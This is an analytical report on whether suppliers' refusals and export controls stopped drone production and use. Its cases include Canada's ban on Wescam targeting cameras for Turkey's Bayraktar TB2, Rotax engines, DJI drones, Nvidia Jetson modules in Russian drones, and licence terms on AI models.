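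Baykar is much less vulnerable. Its contract with a sanctioned Sudanese company exposed it to the same kind of penalty, but it was still able to buy an Italian aircraft maker in 2025, the year the contract became public. The United States sanctioned Turkey's defence procurement agency in 2020 over the purchase of a Russian air-defence system, after expelling the country from the F-35 fighter programme. Crisis Group found that each new round of sanctions appears to have invigorated Turkish production. Canada's halt to sensor sales had a similar result.

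### The chips in a Geran-4

On 12 August 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered relative of the Geran-2, over the Kyiv region. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian Geran-4 drone* (2026) reports that the downed drone contained timing chips dated January, February and March 2026, with markings consistent with those of CTS, an Illinois company.

The claim comes from a report on the wreckage by Ukraine's military intelligence agency. The Kyiv Independent published the report on 24 November. The agency listed date codes on 12 parts, of which seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. A power diode from the American firm Vishay and a microcontroller from STMicroelectronics both dated from February 2026. The microcontroller was marked as assembled and tested in Malaysia. Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022 but did not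 explain the diode. STMicroelectronics cited its trade compliance programme but did not address the part.

A date code shows when a factory made a chip, so these parts can't have come from stocks that Russia built up before the war. The newest was in a finished drone over Kyiv less than six months after it was made. The codes do not show who sold the parts, and counterfeiters copy markings. Ukraine also has an interest in stricter enforcement. Even so, the finding is plausible because it is consistent with the parts found in other wrecks. Ukrainian investigators counted 98 foreign components in the Geran-4, 76 of them from American companies, and found that 81 of 115 parts counted in a Geran-5 from September were American. In the older Geran-2, Chinese parts had reached 65 per cent of the foreign electronics by May 2026. Russia has evidently found Chinese replacements for many of that drone's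 foreign parts, though price may explain the switch as well as sanctions do.

The law firm Gibson Dunn compiled a table of penalties imposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a presentation on 4 November 2026. It lists six corporate penalties over exports to Russia since January 2025, totalling $5.6 million. Two of the six also involved China, so the amount for Russia alone may be smaller. In the same period, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million and Cadence Design Systems $95 million over exports to China. The head of BIS told Congress in July that its penalties had risen more than 18-fold between 2024 and 2025. That rise is compatible with the small total for Russia, because the Cadence fine alone was 17 times as large as the six penalties combined.

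Other signs point to less attention to Russia. The Justice Department disbanded its task force on Russian sanctions and export violations in February 2025. BIS then went more than a year without adding anyone to its blacklist of foreign buyers, until it listed seven companies on 25 November 2026 over diverted AI chips.

Heavier fines on manufacturers might not have kept the chips out of the drone. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says Western parts usually reach Russia through three or four intermediaries in other countries. A manufacturer may have sold lawfully to a distributor and lost track of the goods two sales later. Vlasiuk wants governments to prosecute the intermediaries and hold manufacturers responsible for their final customers. Investigators have many leads, since Ukraine's prosecutors have catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components in Russian weapons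 and sent 28 requests for legal help abroad.

### What a licence can and can't catch

Licensing works best on large aircraft. A TB2 depends on Turkish technicians and bombs, so Ankara could interrupt Ethiopia's supply with a single decision, though the aircraft Ethiopia already had could still fly.

Export restrictions also work on buyers whom officials can name. Once China had listed Teal, a Chinese supplier could no longer claim not to know about the customer. Teal can look for parts elsewhere, and the American rules on approved drones already push it to do so, so the listing may also cost Chinese suppliers some sales.

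Parts are much harder to track. Controls on the Geran-4's components had been in force for four years, yet a chip made that spring still reached the factory. Even when an export application is honest, the buyer can resell the goods. Politico reported that DJI batteries and cameras reached a Russian distributor through the United Arab Emirates in late 2022. A Chinese officer reviewing such a shipment would have seen an Emirati importer on the form, and would have needed to know that firm's customers to object.

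Licensing officers may never review the software a drone uses. China's new controls on autonomous navigation technology apply when a Chinese company transfers that technology to a foreign customer. But nobody needs a licence to download YOLOv5, the neural network that the V2U drone reportedly runs.

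## Refusing to supply parts, chips and commercial drones

The maker of a camera, engine, chip or consumer drone can refuse to sell it, and the government that licenses the sale can block it. The Bayraktar TB2 is the best test of whether such refusals stop a weapon. Its maker, Baykar, lost the drone's camera supplier and, at least on paper, its engine supplier within three weeks in October 2020.

### Canada's camera ban

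A TB2 finds its targets with a turret under the fuselage that holds day and infrared cameras and a laser for guiding bombs. The Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares reports in *Canada again shipping UAV sensors to Türkiye* that in the drone's early years every TB2 used the same turret, the CMX-15D from L3Harris Wescam in Ontario. The group estimates that Canada exported sensors worth up to C$301 million to Turkey between 2017 and early 2020.

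Canada stopped issuing new permits for military exports to Turkey in October 2019, when Turkish troops entered north-eastern Syria. In April 2020 it began allowing exceptions, such as for NATO programmes. After TB2s appeared over Nagorno-Karabakh, Canada's foreign minister suspended the relevant existing permits on 5 October 2020 and more on 16 November.

Global Affairs Canada's *Final report*, the foreign ministry's review of the affair, describes how officials traced one camera. Armenia had published a photograph of a label from a wrecked TB2. Wescam matched the serial number to a camera it had delivered in September 2020, under a permit that named the Turkish navy as the user. Within weeks of delivery, the drone carrying the camera had been wrecked in another country's war.

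Even so, the review found that Baykar had kept its promise not to "divert, re-export or transfer" the cameras. Under Canadian and American practice, a part counts as re-exported only if it leaves the country in the form in which it arrived, and Baykar had built the cameras into a new product, the TB2. But Turkey's government had given a similar assurance in March 2020, and officials concluded that its transfer of TB2s to Azerbaijan could be interpreted as breaking that assurance.

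In April 2021 the minister, Marc Garneau, cancelled the 29 suspended permits, citing "credible evidence" that Canadian technology had reached Azerbaijan without the Canadian government's consent, as Radio Canada International's *Canada cancels 29 high-tech arms exports permits to Turkey* (2021) reports.

Canada approved the permit for the camera from the wreck in September 2019, a month before the freeze, and the freeze left existing permits valid. The camera therefore does not support Project Ploughshares' argument that the diversion would almost certainly have been impossible if Canada had kept the freeze.

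### What the ban cost Turkey

A Turkish analyst quoted in Defense News' *Canadian block on drone parts shows Turkey's defense industry still not independent* (2020) expected the ban to disrupt the production line unless Baykar replaced the camera immediately. The analyst doubted that other foreign suppliers would help, since most were Western or Israeli.

But the state-controlled electronics firm Aselsan was already developing its own camera, CATS. İsmail Demir, who then led Turkey's arms procurement agency, announced its mass production the day after Canada's suspension and later said that the embargo had sped up the work. A news photograph dated 6 November 2020 shows a TB2 carrying a CATS camera. In *TB2 Bayraktar*, a study for Ifri, Péria-Peigné (2023) dates the camera's deployment to the end of 2021. Turkey therefore took about a month to fly a substitute and perhaps a year to bring it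 into regular service.

Péria-Peigné also judges that the Turkish camera performed worse than the Canadian one, but gives no measurements. Aselsan's general manager, Ahmet Akyol, disagrees. In Daily Sabah's *Türkiye says ready to sell once-embargoed drone cameras to Canada* (2024), he says that the company has delivered more than 178 CATS cameras and exported its products to ten countries, and that a newer model, the ASELFLIR-500, outperforms several well-known foreign products by 20 to 30 per cent.

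Turkey's purchases after Canada lifted the ban in January 2024 are better evidence than either opinion. Turkey received C$107.8 million of Canadian military goods that year, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada's Soaring Arms Exports*. Most of it was probably targeting equipment. Global Affairs Canada's *Annual Report on Strategic Goods and Technologies* lists C$60.8 million for 2025, including C$58.5 million in the category that covers military imaging equipment. Turkey would hardly have spent so much if Aselsan could already supply enough cameras as good as the Canadian ones. Some of Baykar's foreign customers may also have insisted on the Canadian model.

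Many of those customers choose the camera themselves. Shephard notes that Turkmenistan displayed a TB2 with a turret from the German firm Hensoldt, while the drones of Morocco, Azerbaijan and Ukraine reportedly have Wescam's. Péria-Peigné writes that export customers prefer to buy the camera separately to escape sanctions. Kuwait may be an example. According to European Security & Defence's *Key programmes bolster Türkiye's defence export boom* (2025), it signed a $370 million contract for TB2s in June 2023. In 2025, Canada exported C$26.2 million of goods in the imaging category to Kuwait, but the Canadian figures do not show what aircraft the equipment was for.

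Canada's ban did not visibly reduce TB2 exports. Most of the drone's foreign customers received it after Canada acted. Poland ordered 24 in May 2021, a month after Canada cancelled the permits, and received the first set in October 2022. Baykar does not publish yearly deliveries, so a dip in 2021 could have gone unnoticed. The war that led to the ban also made the TB2 famous, and sales might have grown even faster with Canadian cameras.

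### Canada's reversal

Canada had tied the end of the freeze to Turkey's approval of Sweden's NATO membership, according to Reuters' *Canada drops weapons export controls to Turkey, including drone technology* (2024). It dropped the restrictions on 29 January 2024, the week after Turkey approved the membership. By then the ban had become a bargaining tool, and Canada lifted it without any announced change in whom Turkey arms.

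The new terms address the gap that the review found. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters No. 1108* (2024), Turkey's government must state whether it will pass an item on to any non-NATO country other than Ukraine, either in its original form or "incorporated into a weapons system". The rule applies only when a Turkish government body is the final user, and it requires Turkey to declare transfers but does not prohibit them. Project Ploughshares doubts that new assurances will work better than Turkey's earlier ones.

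### An engine for light aircraft

The TB2's engine, the Rotax 912, is made by an Austrian subsidiary of the Canadian firm BRP. On 24 October 2020, BRP said it had only just learned that military drones were using its engines, and it suspended deliveries to "countries with unclear usage" (Radio Canada International's *BRP suspends delivery of aircraft engines used in military drones* (2020)).

No government required this refusal. Shephard's *Canadian export freeze on Turkey extends to UAV engines* explains that BRP had certified the engines for commercial use only, but that the EU's dual-use rules did not list this type of engine, so Austrian law did not forbid its sale for armed drones. BRP also could not easily control who got its engines. It had sold some through intermediaries, according to an Austrian newspaper report relayed by Armenpress' *Austrian Rotax suspends supplies of engines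 used in Turkish Bayraktar drones*.

Four years later the TB2 was still flying with the Rotax 912. In October 2024, Altair's *Produkcja seryjna BM-100* (2024) reported that only a few prototypes of a Turkish replacement existed. Baykar kept building and exporting TB2s in the meantime, so it was evidently getting engines somewhere. It may have had stocks, used resellers, or bought from BRP again, but these accounts don't establish which.

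Baykar did not rush to replace the engine. Its general manager, Haluk Bayraktar, told Haber.aero that the engine was not one of the parts that decide whether a mission succeeds, and that early production was too small to justify developing one. Export income later paid for the work. In October 2024 he announced mass production of 200 engines a year, but in April 2025 a TB2 made only the second test flight with the new 100-horsepower TM100. Azman's *Bayraktar TB2 Flies with the Indigenous TM100 Engine* describes the TM100 as an additional option and a backup against sanctions.

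### What Turkish drones still import

Turkey's larger drones depend on foreign engines more than the TB2 does. Baykar began mass production of the Kızılelma, a jet-powered combat drone, in August 2025 with a Ukrainian engine, the AI-322F (Cherevko 2025, *Türkiye launches Kızılelma drone production with Ukrainian AI-322F engine*). The Anka-3, a jet drone from Turkish Aerospace Industries, has also flown on a Ukrainian engine. Turkey's state engine maker is developing a replacement, the TF6000. Quwa points out that Baykar has agreed to supply Indonesia with up to 60 Kızılelmas, which makes a dependable engine more urgent.

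The Ukrainian engine maker Motor Sich is willing to supply Turkey, but Russia can interrupt its work. Russia bombed the company in August 2023, and experts quoted in *Russia sent a message to Turkey when it bombed Motor Sich* (Bekdil, 2023) saw the strike partly as a warning to Ankara. Motor Sich was also supplying engines for the Akıncı at the time, so Péria-Peigné's statement four months earlier that the drone's engine was by then Turkish seems to have been premature.

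Turkey's reliance on American parts is a further weakness. Stein describes a "shadow embargo" that Congress imposed in 2019, and reports mixed results from Turkey's effort to remove American products from its supply chains. Turkish leaders say American restrictions have hindered TB2 sales and reduced attack helicopter exports. Pakistan ordered 30 Turkish T129 attack helicopters in 2018, but the sale collapsed after Washington withheld a licence for their American-designed engines, which had no ready substitute.

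### DJI's rules and the two armies

DJI says its drones are for civilian use. In a statement on 21 April 2022, the company said that its dealers had agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned to use the drones for military purposes, and that it would drop dealers who broke this commitment. Five days later it suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine. It said that it wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat, and that it was not taking a position on either country.

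DJI's suspension covered sales inside Russia and Ukraine, but both armies could buy elsewhere. Ukraine kept buying DJI drones in very large numbers, and DJI parts reached Russia through the United Arab Emirates months after the suspension.

In March 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to block Russian users. The company replied that it could not switch off individual drones. It could mark Ukraine as a no-fly zone in its software, but this would ground drones on both sides, and only if they downloaded the update. Soldiers could avoid the restriction by keeping their drones offline or altering the software, as many did.

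A firm that sells through thousands of shops cannot tell a wedding photographer in Warsaw from a volunteer buying for a brigade, but DJI could have limited bulk orders or asked large dealers to account for their customers. It has not published how many dealers it has dropped, so outsiders cannot tell whether its ban on military sales has any effect.

DJI has since given up some of its control. Its drones used to refuse to take off near airports and other sensitive sites. In much of Europe in 2024, and in the United States in January 2025, it replaced most of these blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, arguing that pilots and regulators are responsible for where drones fly. In 2023 it also stopped selling AeroScope, the receiver that located a drone's operator. Ukrainian officials had complained that Russian units used it to find Ukrainian pilots, and DJI had conceded that the drones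 broadcast the operator's location without encryption. The broadcasts continued after DJI stopped selling the receiver, and soldiers on both sides had reason to disable them.

### Nvidia and the Jetson

Nvidia has said it cuts off distributors who break export rules, but Ukrainian investigators have found its Jetson modules in Russian drones, including the V2U and an upgraded Shahed.

Nvidia sells Jetson modules for robots, cameras and teaching through distributors and web shops. A starter kit from the Orin generation, the type found in the V2U, has sold for $249. A distributor can lawfully sell a box of modules and lose track of them after one or two resales, as happens with other Western chips. Nvidia can punish a distributor if it discovers a violation, but it cannot recall a module or switch it off, because the Jetson works without any connection to the company.

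At the rate of 30 to 50 V2Us a day that one Ukrainian specialist counted in May 2025, Russia would need only about 900 to 1,500 modules a month. A few resellers could buy that many in orders too small to attract attention. The United States bans these exports to Russia, so Nvidia's refusal is backed by law, unlike BRP's. The ban probably makes the modules more expensive and their supply less regular, but no published figure shows by how much.

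Russia also has cheaper alternatives, such as the Chinese Orange Pi, for drones that only follow a target the pilot has marked. Drones that search for their own targets need more computing power, so a shortage of Jetsons would affect them most.

### Licences for software

The maker of an AI model can set rules in its terms of use, but their effect depends on where the model runs. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. OpenAI can examine requests and close accounts because customers use those services through its servers. A jammed drone cannot reach a server, so its software has to run on board. The weapons ban can therefore affect earlier work, such as writing the drone's code or sorting its training images, but a developer who loses access to OpenAI can do that work with a model that anyone can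 download.

Meta lets people download its Llama models under terms that forbid military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on one of them. Meta called this unauthorised but could not take the model back. That month Meta made an exception to the ban for American national security agencies and their contractors.

Open-source licences permit every use, including in weapons, because the standard definition of open source forbids restrictions on any field of activity. The V2U drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, whose licence mainly requires people who distribute modified versions to publish their code. Russian developers may well be breaking that condition, but nobody is likely to sue them.

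One researcher's refusal had just as little effect. Joseph Redmon, the American computer scientist who created the first YOLO networks, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses. Other developers released YOLOv4 that April and YOLOv5 in June.

### Control after the sale

Some suppliers can still restrict a product's use after delivery because it needs their continued support to work. Turkey can do this to customers who depend on it for bombs, maintenance and software upgrades. The American company SpaceX can too, because its Starlink satellite terminals are useless without its network. Russian units had obtained terminals through third countries and mounted some on drones. In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry began allowing only registered terminals to work in Ukraine, which cut off the smuggled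 Russian ones within days.

Wescam's camera, the Rotax engine, the Jetson and a downloaded model all work without their makers' cooperation, although the camera and the engine will eventually need spare parts. DJI keeps some control over its drones because it can change their software, but only if the owners accept the update.

More makers could build in such control, for example by requiring a chip to check in with its manufacturer regularly. But ordinary customers' robots would stop if the check failed, and armies would avoid any product that a foreign company could disable. Export buyers of the TB2 already seem to have a similar concern about cameras.

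### Four conditions

Refusals to supply parts, chips and commercial drones differ in how many other suppliers exist, how easily the buyer can substitute another product, whether the supplier can identify the end user, and whether a government backs the refusal.

| Supplier and product | Other suppliers | Substitution | Sees the end user | Government backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wescam, targeting camera | Few in 2020; at least three by 2025 | About a year, with worse performance at first | Partly; permits named a user | Yes, until 2024 | TB2 exports grew |
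| Rotax, engine | No Turkish one in production in 2024 | Slow; Baykar saw little need | No | No | TB2s still used it in 2024 |
| DJI, camera drones | Several, but smaller | Possible at a higher price | No | No in 2022; a Chinese ban on known military use from 2023 | Drones kept arriving |
| Nvidia, Jetson | Several | Easy for tracking, harder for target search | Rarely, after the first sale | Yes, from Washington | Modules in Russian drones |
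| YOLO, detection software | Many, free | Easy | No | No | Successors within months |
| OpenAI, hosted AI services | Several | Easy with downloadable models | Yes, through the account | Not generally | Can close accounts, not stop the work |

Government backing was not enough when the other conditions were missing. Canada's ban was backed by export law and a permit that named the user, but it failed because Turkey could make or buy another camera. The United States can fine anyone who ships a Jetson to Russia, but it has trouble enforcing this because nobody can see where a cheap module goes. The helicopter engine avoided both problems because Turkey had no replacement ready and the contract named the buyer.

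Refusing to supply a part can also bring in new suppliers, so the same refusal may achieve less the next time. Canada's ban gave Aselsan a guaranteed customer and a reason to hurry, and in October 2026 Shephard listed Turkey's independent supply chain among the reasons for the Akıncı's export success.

Canada was also largely alone in refusing to supply the camera. A turret from the German firm Hensoldt was on a TB2 for Turkmenistan by early 2022, and Fiorenza reports in *IDEF 2025* that the Italian firm Leonardo proposed its own targeting turret for the TB2 and the Akıncı in July 2025. If Germany and Italy, both NATO allies of Canada, had kept their firms out of the market while Canada's ban lasted, Baykar's customers would have had far fewer alternatives to the early Turkish camera, which at least one analyst considered inferior.
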